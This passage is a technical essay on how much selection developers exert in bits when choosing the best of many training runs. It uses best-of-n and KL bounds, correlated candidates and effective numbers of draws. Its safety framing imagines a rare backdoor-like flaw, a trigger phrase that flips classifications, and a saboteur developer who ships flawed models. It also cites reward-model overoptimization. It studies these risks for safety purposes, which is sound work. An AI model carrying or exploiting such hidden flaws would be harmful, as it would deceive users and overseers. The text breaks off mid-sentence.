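# Effective number of draws when developers select seeds, checkpoints and hyperparameters

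## Measuring selection among training runs in bits

Machine-learning developers usually train many versions of a model, score each one on a test, and release the version that scores best. This selection moves the released model away from what a typical run of the same training procedure would have produced. The size of that shift can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory. A developer applies one bit of selection by ruling out the worse half of everything the procedure might produce and choosing a model at random from the better half.

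Suppose a company wants a model that sorts customers' emails into urgent and not urgent. An engineer collects labelled emails, trains on most of them and sets aside 500 as a validation set, which she uses only to compare models. Before training, she chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model makes after each batch of examples. She also picks a seed, an integer that starts the random number generator and so determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training emails. A different seed with the same settings gives a different model. During each run, the software saves copies of the weights at intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint that the company could ship.

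The developer tries ten hyperparameter settings with ten seeds each and saves ten checkpoints from each run, which gives her 1,000 candidates from 100 runs. A candidate is any trained model she could have shipped. She computes each candidate's validation score, which here is the share of the 500 emails it sorts correctly, and ships the candidate with the highest score.

Now suppose that a small fraction p of the models this procedure produces have a dangerous flaw that the 500 emails do not reveal, such as marking any email that contains a certain phrase as not urgent. If the engineer shipped a candidate at random, it would have the flaw with probability p. She ships the highest-scoring candidate instead, so the probability is higher if flawed models tend to score well. A safety argument that the flaw is rare among training runs is therefore incomplete unless it also bounds how much the selection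 could have multiplied p.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives some reason to take the worry seriously. It studied language models whose answers are scored by another model, which is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Pushing that score too high can make the answers worse by the standard it was meant to represent. The paper examined choosing among one model's answers, while a developer chooses among whole models, but the algebra is the same. Most of the results below come from the literature on choosing answers.

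### The base distribution and two measures of distance from it

The shift is measured from a base distribution, P, which is the distribution of the final model if the same search were run with its choices made at random, without looking at scores. In the example, that means picking one of the ten settings, a seed and a checkpoint at random. P includes the effect of everything the engineer decided beforehand. If she left out high learning rates because they had failed on an earlier project, that decision shapes P and does not count towards the selection she exerts now. A figure in bits therefore means little unless the reader knows which base distribution it refers to.

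Let Q be the distribution of the model she ships. The largest probability ratio is the maximum of Q(A)/P(A) over all sets A of possible models, such as the set of all models with the flaw. This ratio can be used to answer the safety question directly, because no trait can become more likely by a larger factor. Its base-2 logarithm is the worst-case number of bits.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is instead an average. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* gives a definition, which it traces to Kullback and Leibler (1951), of the information a single draw carries for telling two distributions apart. This information is the logarithm of the ratio of the draw's probabilities under the two distributions. The KL divergence of Q from P averages that logarithm over models drawn from Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

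OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization someone has done, and includes a case where the average and maximum log ratios are equal. In this case, a developer keeps training new models until one clears a fixed bar, then ships it. If one random model in eight clears the bar, selection makes each of those models eight times as likely as before and rules out the rest. The ratio is 8 for every model that could be shipped, so both measures equal 3 bits. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that if a share w of draws can clear the bar, both measures equal log(1/w) and the developer needs 1/w draws on average.

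### What n independent draws allow

Most developers produce some number n of candidates and choose one, rather than stopping once a candidate meets a threshold. For now, we assume that the candidates are independent draws from P. The following bound needs only elementary probability (own derivation).

Take any set A of models. The developer can ship a model from A only if at least one of the n candidates lies in A. Each candidate misses A with probability 1 − P(A), and because the draws are independent, all n miss it with probability (1 − P(A))^n. Therefore

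Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))^n ≤ n P(A).

The second inequality holds because n P(A) is the expected number of candidates in A, and the chance of having at least one cannot exceed that number.

This argument holds whether the developer chooses by validation score, by a mixture of scores and impressions, or by flipping a coin. It holds even if she is a saboteur who inspects every candidate for the flaw and ships a flawed one whenever there is one. Her probability of shipping a flawed candidate is then exactly 1 − (1 − P(A))^n, so tightening the bound requires an assumption about how the developer chooses.

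If one random model in a million has a flaw, choosing among ten candidates can raise the probability of that flaw to at most about one in 100,000, and choosing among a thousand can raise it to at most about one in 1,000. Choosing among n candidates can multiply a flaw's probability p by nearly n as long as np is small. If one model in a thousand has the flaw, choosing among a thousand can raise the probability to 63%, while the simpler bound np is already 100% and rules nothing out. In bits, the increase is at most log2 n, which is 3.32 for ten draws and 9.97 for a thousand. Each doubling of the number of draws adds one bit to this limit.

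### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. It is a milder rule than the saboteur's, and we can write down its exact effect on every model.

Each possible model has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base distribution that scores below it, so a model with u = 0.9 beats 90% of random models. If ties have probability zero, the rank of a random model is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1. The winner's rank is the largest of n such numbers. It lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, and differentiating gives the density n u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a model at rank u by n u^(n−1). With ten draws, models in roughly the top 23% of the base distribution become more likely and the rest become less likely. With a thousand draws, only those in the top 0.7% become more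 likely. The factor approaches n as u approaches 1, so best-of-n approaches the worst-case ratio for traits that only the highest scorers have.

The KL divergence is the winner's average of log(n u^(n−1)), which splits into

log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).

Integrating log u against the density n u^(n−1) gives −1/n, and so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n the subtracted term is close to 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

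| | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 1,000 |
| Worst case, log n | 2.30 nats = 3.32 bits | 6.91 nats = 9.97 bits |
| KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n | 1.40 nats = 2.02 bits | 5.91 nats = 8.52 bits |

The gap between the rows matters when someone converts bits back into a multiple of p. With a thousand draws, a flaw confined to the very best scorers becomes almost 1,000 times as likely. Using the KL value gives 2^8.52, or about 368, which is too low by a factor of 2.7 as a limit on how much more likely a flaw can become. The KL value is lower because it averages over all winners, and most of them fall somewhat short of the very top. Claims about a particular rare trait therefore need the worst-case figure, while the KL divergence is the better summary of how far the choice moves the model as a whole.

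In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derived bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that connects the two. Each divergence has an order, which controls how much weight the largest ratios get. The divergence of order 1 is the KL divergence, and as the order increases from 1, Mroueh's bound rises from log n − (n − 1)/n towards log n.

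Developers often use a less tidy rule than "take the highest score", but no rule can produce a larger KL divergence if the draws are independent (own derivation). Let f be the factor by which an arbitrary rule multiplies each model's probability, and let g = n u^(n−1) be the factor under best-of-n. For any number t, the average excess of f over t under the base distribution, counting zero where f falls below t, equals the largest value of Q(A) − t P(A) over all sets A. By the bound for independent draws, this is at most the largest value of 1 − (1 − p)^n − tp over all p between 0 and 1, which equals the average excess of g over t. So f has no more average excess than g for any t, and both factors average 1. By a standard result, the average of any convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, is then no greater for f than for g. The KL divergence is the base average of f log f, which is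 convex in f. A developer who picks one of a thousand independent candidates by an undocumented mixture of scores and hunches therefore also stays within 8.52 bits.

OpenAI reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws to reach the same level. Choosing the best of a thousand candidates comes to 5.91 nats. The 10-nat figure applies to answers optimized against one generation of learned scoring models, and selection among whole models could become harmful at a very different level, so the gap doesn't show that choosing among a thousand candidates is safe.

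### When the formula overstates the selection

Beirami and colleagues showed that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, and that the true value can be far lower. Researchers had quoted the formula as exact for several years.

Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. The probability of the good outcome can at most double, from 1/2 to 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, whereas the formula gives 8.52 bits for a thousand draws.

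The proof places the outcomes along the line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each a stretch as long as its base probability. An outcome on the stretch from a to b wins with probability b^n − a^n. Its contribution to the true KL divergence depends only on that probability and the length of the stretch. The formula instead integrates n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) along the stretch, as if models at its upper end were better than models at its lower end. The integral is at least as large as the true contribution, because the difference between them is b^n − a^n times a KL divergence, which is never negative. Adding up the stretches gives the inequality.

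Mroueh proved the same bound differently. He wrote the scores as increasing functions of exponential random variables, for which the formula is exact, and then used the fact that passing two distributions through the same function can never increase the KL divergence between them. In his proof, equality requires that the score have a continuous distribution and identify the outcome uniquely. The upper bound still follows without those conditions, even when different outcomes share a score.

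The formula overshoots more when the same outcome is more likely to turn up twice. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no outcome has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With this bound, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 nats for a thousand draws requires that no outcome be likelier than one in ten million. Their calculations for equally likely outcomes suggest a weaker requirement, because the gap stays small as long as n is well below the number of outcomes. Once n passes that number, the true value levels off while the formula's value keeps rising. They also tested Gemma 9B, a Google language model, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability. On these prompts, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws.

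Training runs with different seeds almost never end in identical weights, but their scores can still tie. Accuracy on 500 emails can take only 501 values, and good candidates cluster in a few of them. Suppose the scores fall into 20 equally likely levels and the engineer breaks ties at random. Even a thousand draws can then at most place the winner in the top level, which makes models in that level 20 times as likely to be chosen as with a single draw, or 4.32 bits of selection (own calculation). If she breaks ties by reading sample outputs, she is in effect using a finer score, which can restore the bits lost to ties. A log of validation scores would not show how she broke them, so the 4.32-bit figure is safe to quote only where tie-breaking was random.

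### From ranks to scores

Bits measure how far the choice moves the distribution of models. Developers see something else, a gain in points on a score, and the link between the two is the expected maximum of n draws. If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, one can measure the winner's lead in standard deviations above the average candidate. The average lead is

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

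where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) the probability of a value below x. This is the density of the winner's rank again, with Φ(x) in the place of u. The integral has no simple closed form in general, but a computer evaluates it easily, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) includes a few lines of code that do so.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists E(n) as 1.54 for ten draws. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which is 3.24 for a thousand draws, so a hundred times as many candidates roughly doubles the lead. If the engineer's candidates average 90% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten scores about 91.5% on average and the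 best of a thousand about 93.2%. The best score varies between searches, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 points for ten draws and 0.35 for a thousand, by a companion formula in the same paper.

Textbooks often approximate the expected maximum of n standard normal draws as √(2 log n). This is an upper bound and a poor estimate at these sizes, giving 2.15 for ten draws and 3.72 for a thousand. Mroueh used the KL divergence to prove a tighter bound. If the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain from best-of-n is at most σ√(2(log n − (n − 1)/n)). This gives 1.67σ for ten draws and 3.44σ for a thousand, both within 10% of the exact values for normal scores.

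### What real development does differently

These results assume an idealized developer who sees each candidate's exact score, fixes her search in advance and draws her n candidates independently. In practice, 500 emails give only an estimate of each score, so part of the winner's lead is luck. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* states that, for choices among answers, the value of best-of-n "depends critically on the quality" of the score used to choose. Working engineers also use early results to decide what to train next. The email engineer's thousand candidates are not independent, because ten checkpoints from one run share a seed, their settings and much of their training. If one of them has the flaw, its neighbours probably have it too.

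## Correlated candidates: which part of the bound still holds

The chance of shipping a model from a set A is at most n P(A), even when the n candidates are correlated. The tighter bound, 1 − (1 − P(A))^n, relies on the candidates being independent, because it comes from multiplying their chances of missing A.

### The factor n survives any dependence

The average number of candidates in A is the sum of the n separate probabilities, because averages add up whether or not the candidates are independent. The chance that A contains at least one candidate cannot exceed that average. If each candidate taken alone follows the base distribution P, every term in the sum is P(A), and so

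Q(A) ≤ Pr(at least one candidate in A) ≤ n P(A).

This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. Statisticians who run n tests at once use it to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, by giving each test a false-alarm rate of 5%/n. This is the Bonferroni correction. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on ...*, note that the correction is valid for every type of dependence between the tests. But it can be far too strict. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, call it "needlessly conservative for correlated tests". Likewise, log n is a valid worst-case limit on selection however the candidates are correlated, but it can be far too loose. The engineer's thousand candidates allow at most 9.97 bits, and the actual figure may be lower if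 they are correlated.

Each of the developer's candidates follows the distribution for its own setting, such as a particular learning rate, while P picks a setting at random. The proof still works because the n candidates' probabilities of A average to P(A), so they add up to nP(A) (own derivation). It would fail if she moved later runs towards settings that had scored well, because the candidates would then no longer follow P on average.

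For less rare flaws, dependence between candidates can raise a saboteur's chance of finding a flawed one. If one model in a thousand has the flaw and the saboteur has a thousand candidates, that chance is at most 63% when the candidates are independent, but when they are dependent the only general limit is np, which here is 100%.

### Why the sharper KL formula can fail

Beirami et al. and Mroueh assumed independent draws when they proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence can exceed that limit when candidates are dependent.

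*Convex bounds for last passage percolation with dependent identically distributed weights* (Meilijson, 2026) describes an arrangement of candidates with a common base distribution that makes the maximum as large as the union bound allows. One of the n candidates, chosen at random, gets a rank drawn uniformly from the top 1/n of the base distribution, and every other candidate gets one drawn uniformly from the remaining 1 − 1/n. Each candidate has a 1/n chance of being the one in the top 1/n, so its rank taken alone is still uniform between 0 and 1. Yet every search contains exactly one candidate from the top 1/n, and that candidate has the highest rank.

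The winner's rank is therefore uniform on an interval of length 1/n, with density n. Selection has made every possible winner exactly n times as likely, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is log n. This is 3.32 bits for ten candidates and 9.97 bits for a thousand, whereas the sharper formula gives 2.02 and 8.52. The KL divergence cannot exceed log n, because the union bound keeps every ratio at or below n (own derivation). With dependent candidates, log n is the safe upper bound for both measures, and the sharper formula can be too low by up to 1.44 bits.

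Independent draws do worse than the extremal arrangement because some searches have several candidates in the top 1/n and others have none. *Sharp Anti-Concentration Inequalities for Extremum Statistics via Copulas* (2025) compares the two for a top fraction ε slightly larger than 1/n. At least one of n independent draws lands in that fraction with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is about 63% when n is large, while the extremal arrangement always puts a candidate there.

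An ordinary grid search can do the same. Suppose that the engineer trains one model at each of ten learning rates and, for simplicity, that the seed does not affect the score. A random draw from the base distribution has a 1/10 chance of using the best learning rate. Her grid always contains the best rate, so she always ships the model trained at that rate and exerts the full 3.32 bits. Ten independent random draws from the same list would include the best rate only 65% of the time.

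Space-filling searches, which spread trials evenly over a range, have a similar effect. One version divides the range of a hyperparameter into n equal parts and draws one value at random from each. If the score rises steadily along the range, the last part holds the top 1/n of models and exactly one candidate falls in it, so selecting the best candidate reaches the full log n. Real searches will usually stay below that, since seeds shift the scores and good settings may be scattered over several parts. Even so, a developer who quotes log n − (n − 1)/n for a grid search is relying on a theorem that doesn't cover such searches.

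The difference in validation score is small. For normally distributed scores, the extremal arrangement raises the winner's average score from 1.54 to 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for ten candidates, and from 3.24 to 3.37 for a thousand (own calculation). It also makes little difference for traits much rarer than one in n, because 1 − (1 − p)^n is then already close to np. Hartigan (2013), in *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, similarly observes that upper bounds on the far tail of the maximum are nearly the same with and without independence.

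### An effective number for each trait

The union bound holds even under the worst dependence, but most dependence between training runs makes the bound looser, because similar candidates give the engineer fewer real alternatives. An effective number of draws measures the number of these alternatives, but it has to be defined for a particular trait.

Let A be the set of models with the trait and p its probability under the base distribution. The effective number m for A is the solution of

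1 − (1 − p)^m = Pr(at least one candidate in A).

Here m is the number of independent draws that would be as likely as the actual candidates to include a model with the trait. If h is the probability on the right, then m = log(1 − h)/log(1 − p). Halle and colleagues use the same formula for genetic studies, where A is the event that a test gives a false alarm. Selection can raise the log probability of the trait by at most log m, rather than log n, because Q(A) ≤ h ≤ mp.

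The same thousand candidates can have very different values of m. Suppose each of the engineer's 100 runs has its own seed, and consider three ways a flaw with p = 1/10,000 might arise (own calculation).

| How the flaw arises | m | Chance that some candidate has it | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the training data that all runs share | 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Afresh with each seed, and then in every checkpoint of that run | 100 | 1.0% | 6.64 |
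| Afresh at each checkpoint | 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.97 |

The first row could describe a batch of mislabelled emails, where p is the chance that such a batch entered the data. Either every candidate has the flaw or none does, so choosing among them can't make the flaw more likely. In the second row, saving more checkpoints doesn't increase m, which would still be 100 with 50 checkpoints per run instead of ten. If the engineer had reused the same ten seeds for every setting, and the flaw depended only on the seed, m would be 10. The last row is an extreme case, since neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training.

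A statement such as "our thousand candidates were equivalent to about a hundred independent ones" is therefore incomplete unless it names the trait. Particle physicists have a related problem when they search a range of possible masses for a new particle, because the chance of finding a false signal depends on how widely they look. Grosso and colleagues point out that this chance can be calculated over one mass range, a programme of searches or everything a laboratory does, and they ask analysts to say which they used.

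The effective number is never below 1, because at least one candidate is at least as likely as the average to have the trait. It can exceed n, as in Meilijson's arrangement, where some candidate is certain to fall in the top 1/n, which no finite number of independent draws can guarantee. *Optimizing effective numbers of tests by vine copula modeling* (2020) gives a condition of positive dependence under which its version of the effective number cannot exceed n. Roughly, low values of some scores must make a low value of another more likely. Without such a condition, the union bound still keeps m close to n or below it when np is small.

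Halle and colleagues also show that the effective numbers of independent groups add if the threshold that defines A is the same in each group. This is because the probabilities of finding no such candidate multiply across groups, so their logarithms add. If the ten checkpoints of a run were equivalent to three independent draws for some flaw, 100 independent runs of the same kind would be equivalent to 300.

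### Scores with equal correlation

For traits tied to high scores, m depends on how the scores vary together. The simplest model gives every candidate a normally distributed score and every pair of candidates the same correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the scores are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. In units of the standard deviation, with the average set to zero, each score can be written as

√ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (own part),

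where the shared part is one normal draw for the whole search and the own parts are independent normal draws. The shared part might reflect the training data. It moves all candidates up or down together, so it does not affect which one wins, and it averages zero over many searches. The winner's average lead therefore comes from the own parts alone and equals √(1 − ρ) E(n), where E(n) is the average lead among n independent draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to obtain the averages and variances of ranked scores at any ρ from those at ρ = 0.

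For a thousand candidates and ρ = 0.5, the lead falls from 3.24 to 2.29 standard deviations. About 56 independent draws would produce the same lead, which corresponds to log2 56 = 5.81 bits instead of 9.97.

There is a rough rule for this reduction. For large n, E(n) is close to √(2 log n), so matching the leads requires 2 log m ≈ 2(1 − ρ) log n, and therefore

log m ≈ (1 − ρ) log n.

At ρ = 0.5 the rule halves the number of bits, from 9.97 to 4.98, and gives m = 32. The error comes from √(2 log n), which is a poor approximation at these sizes.

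Matching the KL divergence instead of the average lead gives an effective number of 39 draws rather than 56. The part of the score that candidates share makes the winner's score vary more from search to search, with a standard deviation of 0.75 against 0.35 for independent candidates. If the winning score is treated as normally distributed, its KL divergence from the base distribution of scores is about 3.9 bits, the same as for 39 independent draws (own calculation). Neither number can be used for rare traits.

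### Why the discount disappears for rare extremes

For the set of models that score more than x standard deviations above the average candidate, the effective number rises steeply with x when there are a thousand candidates and ρ = 0.5 (own calculation, by numerical integration).

| Threshold x | Share of random models above it | Effective number m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 46 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 140 |
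| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 381 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 706 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 918 |

As the threshold x rises, m approaches the full 1,000 for any ρ below 1. If one candidate scores exactly x, a second candidate's score has a mean of ρx and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To reach x as well, the second candidate must score x√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations above that mean. This distance grows with x, so the chance that the second candidate also clears the threshold falls towards zero. The chance that at least one candidate clears x is then almost exactly the sum of the separate chances, np, so m approaches n (own derivation).

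A moderately high score often reflects a good shared part, which raises all candidates' scores at once. An extreme score also requires the candidate's own part to be exceptional, and each candidate has a separate chance of that.

Halle and colleagues provide a check on these numbers. They calculated the two-sided threshold that gives a thousand equally correlated tests a 5% chance of any false alarm. Their results imply effective numbers of about 961, 844, 671 and 484 for correlations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At a correlation of 0.4, matching the average lead would have given about 100. The larger number, 484, applies here because the threshold lies almost four standard deviations from the average.

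The rise with the threshold also occurs when correlations are unequal. In a search for a particle of unknown mass, results at neighbouring masses are correlated because they use overlapping data. Physicists describe the extent of such a search by its trial factor, which is the chance of a given excess anywhere in the range divided by its chance at one fixed mass. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found that for large excesses the factor grows in proportion to the size of the excess in standard deviations. According to *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the searches that led to the Higgs boson had trial factors of about 20 to 30.

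A developer who measures a correlation of 0.5 among her validation scores could therefore conclude that a thousand candidates amount to 56 independent ones, and be wrong by a factor of 12 about a flaw found only in models five standard deviations above average. The normal model is also an assumption that far from the average, and a thousand scores provide almost no evidence about it. If extreme scores had a common cause, such as a leak of validation emails into the training data, m could stay near 1 however high the threshold. For rare traits, log n is the limit to use unless the developer has a specific reason to believe that the candidates share the trait.

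### Long series of checkpoints

Adjacent checkpoints within a run are more alike than distant ones, so equal correlation describes them poorly. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) reviews the statistician Leadbetter's theory of the largest values in such series. The theory's central quantity, the extremal index θ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly high values cluster.

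The extremal index is defined for a series whose threshold u rises with its length n, so that the average number of values above u approaches a fixed number τ. For independent values, the chance that none exceeds u approaches e^(−τ). If the chance for a dependent series approaches e^(−θτ) instead, with the same θ for every τ, then θ is its extremal index. Equivalently, the maximum of the series behaves like the maximum of θn independent draws (*Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, 2020). High values then tend to arrive in clusters of average size 1/θ, although *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) notes a known counterexample.

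For example (own derivation), suppose each checkpoint's score is the larger of two independent random numbers, one shared with the previous checkpoint and the other with the next. A very high number then appears in two adjacent scores, so clusters have size 2. The scores of n checkpoints use n + 1 random numbers, whereas n independent scores of the same kind would use 2n. The maximum therefore behaves like that of (n + 1)/2 independent draws, and θ = 1/2. With a thousand checkpoints, m is about 500.

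Neighbouring values can be correlated without clustering in the limit. Hartigan cites a result by Berman for normal series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. If the correlation between two values, multiplied by the logarithm of the distance between them, tends to zero as that distance grows, the maximum eventually behaves as if the values were independent, so θ = 1. Convergence can be slow. One series examined by Halle and colleagues has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 at distance two, and so on. It meets Berman's condition, but their threshold for a thousand values implies an effective number of about 588. Using θ = 1 at that threshold would overstate the number of draws by about 70%.

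The theory also requires the series to be stationary, which means that any two stretches of the same length have the same statistical behaviour. Training runs tend to violate this requirement. Validation scores usually climb early in training, so at best a late plateau is stationary. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) extends the theory to some series that change over time.

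The other condition is that high values in distant parts of the series be almost independent. *Explicit Conditions for the Convergence of Point Processes Associated to Stationary Arrays* (2009) states Leadbetter's version, in which the remaining dependence must vanish across a gap that is short compared with the whole series. Checkpoints from one run share a seed and hyperparameters, and if these permanently raise or lower the run's scores, no gap is long enough to remove the dependence. An extremal index can then describe only the fluctuations around that run's own level.

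The email engineer has ten checkpoints per run, too few to apply a theory of long series. She can still bound m from both sides if her 100 runs are independent given the training data (own derivation). Each run counts as at least one draw for any trait, however similar its checkpoints are, and by the union bound it counts as at most about ten for a rare trait. Her 1,000 candidates therefore count as between 100 and about 1,000 draws, so the worst-case limit for a rare flaw is between 6.64 and 9.97 bits.

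## Estimating an effective number of draws from training records

For each of the thousand candidates, the email engineer's records give a validation score and list which of the 500 emails the candidate sorted correctly. These lists show how much any two candidates' mistakes overlap. Survey statisticians, geneticists and investors have formulas that turn this kind of information into an effective number of draws. For the same thousand candidates, the formulas can give anything from 2 to 750 because they were designed to answer different questions.

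All of them start with the same steps. The engineer makes a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each email, and enters 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake. She computes the correlation between every pair of rows, which gives a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal. Then she reduces the matrix to one number.

Some records contain only the share of items on which two candidates agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. If both have accuracy a and they agree on a share η of the items, the correlation between them is

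ρ = 1 − (1 − η)/(2a(1 − a)).

Two candidates that each sort 90% of emails correctly would agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes were independent. Agreement of 91% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5 between their mistakes.

This correlation measures how much luck two candidates' scores share (own derivation). If the engineer kept her candidates fixed and scored them on 500 fresh emails, each score would move a little depending on which emails she drew, and the correlation between the movements of two scores would equal the correlation between the two rows. An effective number computed from the matrix therefore describes how many separate chances the search had of getting a lucky score. It doesn't describe how much the candidates' true quality, their accuracy on unlimited fresh emails, varies from one training run to the next. She needs the scores themselves, grouped by setting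 and seed, to estimate that variation.

### Five ways to reduce the matrix to one number

The oldest idea compares averages. If n scores have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one score. For m independent scores, the factor would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians use this formula when they interview several people from the same village, whose answers tend to be alike. With ρ = 0.5, m is 2.00 for a thousand candidates and still about 2 for a million, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ. If the correlations are unequal, m is n² divided by the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix.

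The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. The eigenvalues give the variance along each of n uncorrelated directions and add up to n. If k directions had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be k. In the example, one eigenvalue is 500.5 and the other 999 are 0.5 each, so the ratio is 3.99.

Geneticists need an effective number because they test many DNA variants at once, and people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. According to *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, the formula of Cheverud and Nyholt is

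m = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/n),

where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues. It is 0 for independent tests, which gives m = n, and n for identical ones, which gives m = 1. In the example it is 250, and m is 750. Geneticists put this number into a correction for the smallest of many p-values, as *Discovering joint associations between disease and gene pairs* does. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. If the smallest is P, the corrected value is 1 − (1 − P)^m, the same relation that defines the effective number for a trait.

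The participation ratio and the Cheverud–Nyholt formula from genetics both depend on the data only through q, the average squared correlation between different candidates (own derivation). For n candidates, the participation ratio is n/(1 + (n − 1)q), and the Cheverud–Nyholt formula gives 1 + (n − 1)(1 − q). With n = 1,000 and q = 0.25, the first is about 4 and the second about 750. This difference comes from the formulas, since both use the same measured correlations.

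*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) covers investors who test many strategies and report the best. Its estimate of the number of independent trials is m = ρ + (1 − ρ)n, where n is the number of strategies tested and ρ is their average correlation. The estimate falls linearly from n for uncorrelated strategies to 1 for identical ones, and is 500.5 in the example.

López de Prado and Lewis (2019), in *Detection of false investment strategies using unsupervised learning methods*, instead sort the strategies into groups and count the groups. They convert each correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), and treat two strategies as close if their distances to all the others are similar. They then use k-means, a standard algorithm, to split the strategies into k groups, for every k from 2 to n − 1 and from several random starts. To compare the results, they compute each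 strategy's average distance a to its own group and average distance b to the nearest other group. The strategy's silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b). They keep the grouping whose silhouette scores have the highest ratio of mean to standard deviation, and if more than two of its groups are worse than average, they try regrouping those.

In tests on random correlation matrices for 20 to 160 strategies, with between 3 and 80 planted groups, the method often recovered the exact number of groups, with some outliers. When all correlations are equal, though, there are no groups to find. Every a equals every b, so all silhouette scores are zero and no grouping beats another (own derivation).

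| Method | m for n = 1,000, ρ = 0.5 | Bits | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean | 2.00 | 1.00 | How precise is the average of all the scores? |
| Participation ratio | 3.99 | 2.00 | Over how many directions does the variation spread? |
| Matching the expected maximum | 56 | 5.81 | How far ahead is the winner on average? |
| Interpolation | 500.5 | 8.97 | None exactly: it is a line between two known cases |
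| Cheverud–Nyholt | 750 | 9.55 | How strict should a test for false alarms be? |
| Clustering | undefined | – | How many families of similar candidates are there? |

Effective numbers based on the variance of the mean or the participation ratio are unsuitable for measuring selection. As the developer adds candidates, they level off at 1/ρ and 1/ρ² respectively, while the winner's average lead keeps growing without limit. Using either would imply that choosing among a million candidates exerts no more selection than choosing among a thousand.

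The participation ratio also depends on how many items the engineer has. Correlations measured on 500 emails contain random errors, and squaring them makes these errors look like similarity. A thousand candidates with independent mistakes would have an average squared correlation of about 1/499, which would lower the participation ratio from 1,000 to 333. The genetics formula would still give 998 (own calculation).

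Cheverud and Nyholt's number is more relevant to the safety question, but it is only an approximation. Halle and colleagues' thresholds imply an effective number of 484 at a correlation of 0.4, where the formula gives 840. A geneticist who uses 840 sets too strict a threshold and misses some real effects. A developer who uses 840 to bound the effect of selection at that threshold overestimates it, which is the safer error. At higher thresholds, however, the formula can give too low a number. At a correlation of 0.5 and six standard deviations above average, the effective number is 918, but the formula gives 750.

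Geneticists have proposed several replacements. Li and Ji's version sums the fractional parts of the eigenvalues and adds 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1. It gives 501 in the example and 601 at a correlation of 0.4, nearer to 484. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that it agreed well with simulations of tests on stretches of DNA.

The correction is often small. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* counted four highly correlated blood measurements as 3.41 independent ones, and 262,684 tests as 185,719, a reduction of half a bit in the number of tests.

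### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Finance researchers have gone furthest in using an effective number to discount the best of many results. An investor tests a strategy on historical prices and computes its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns. If she tests hundreds of strategies with no merit, the best will still have a high Sharpe ratio. The strategies correspond to the candidates in the email example, and the trading days correspond to the items.

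The correction starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of K independent strategies without merit would reach on average:

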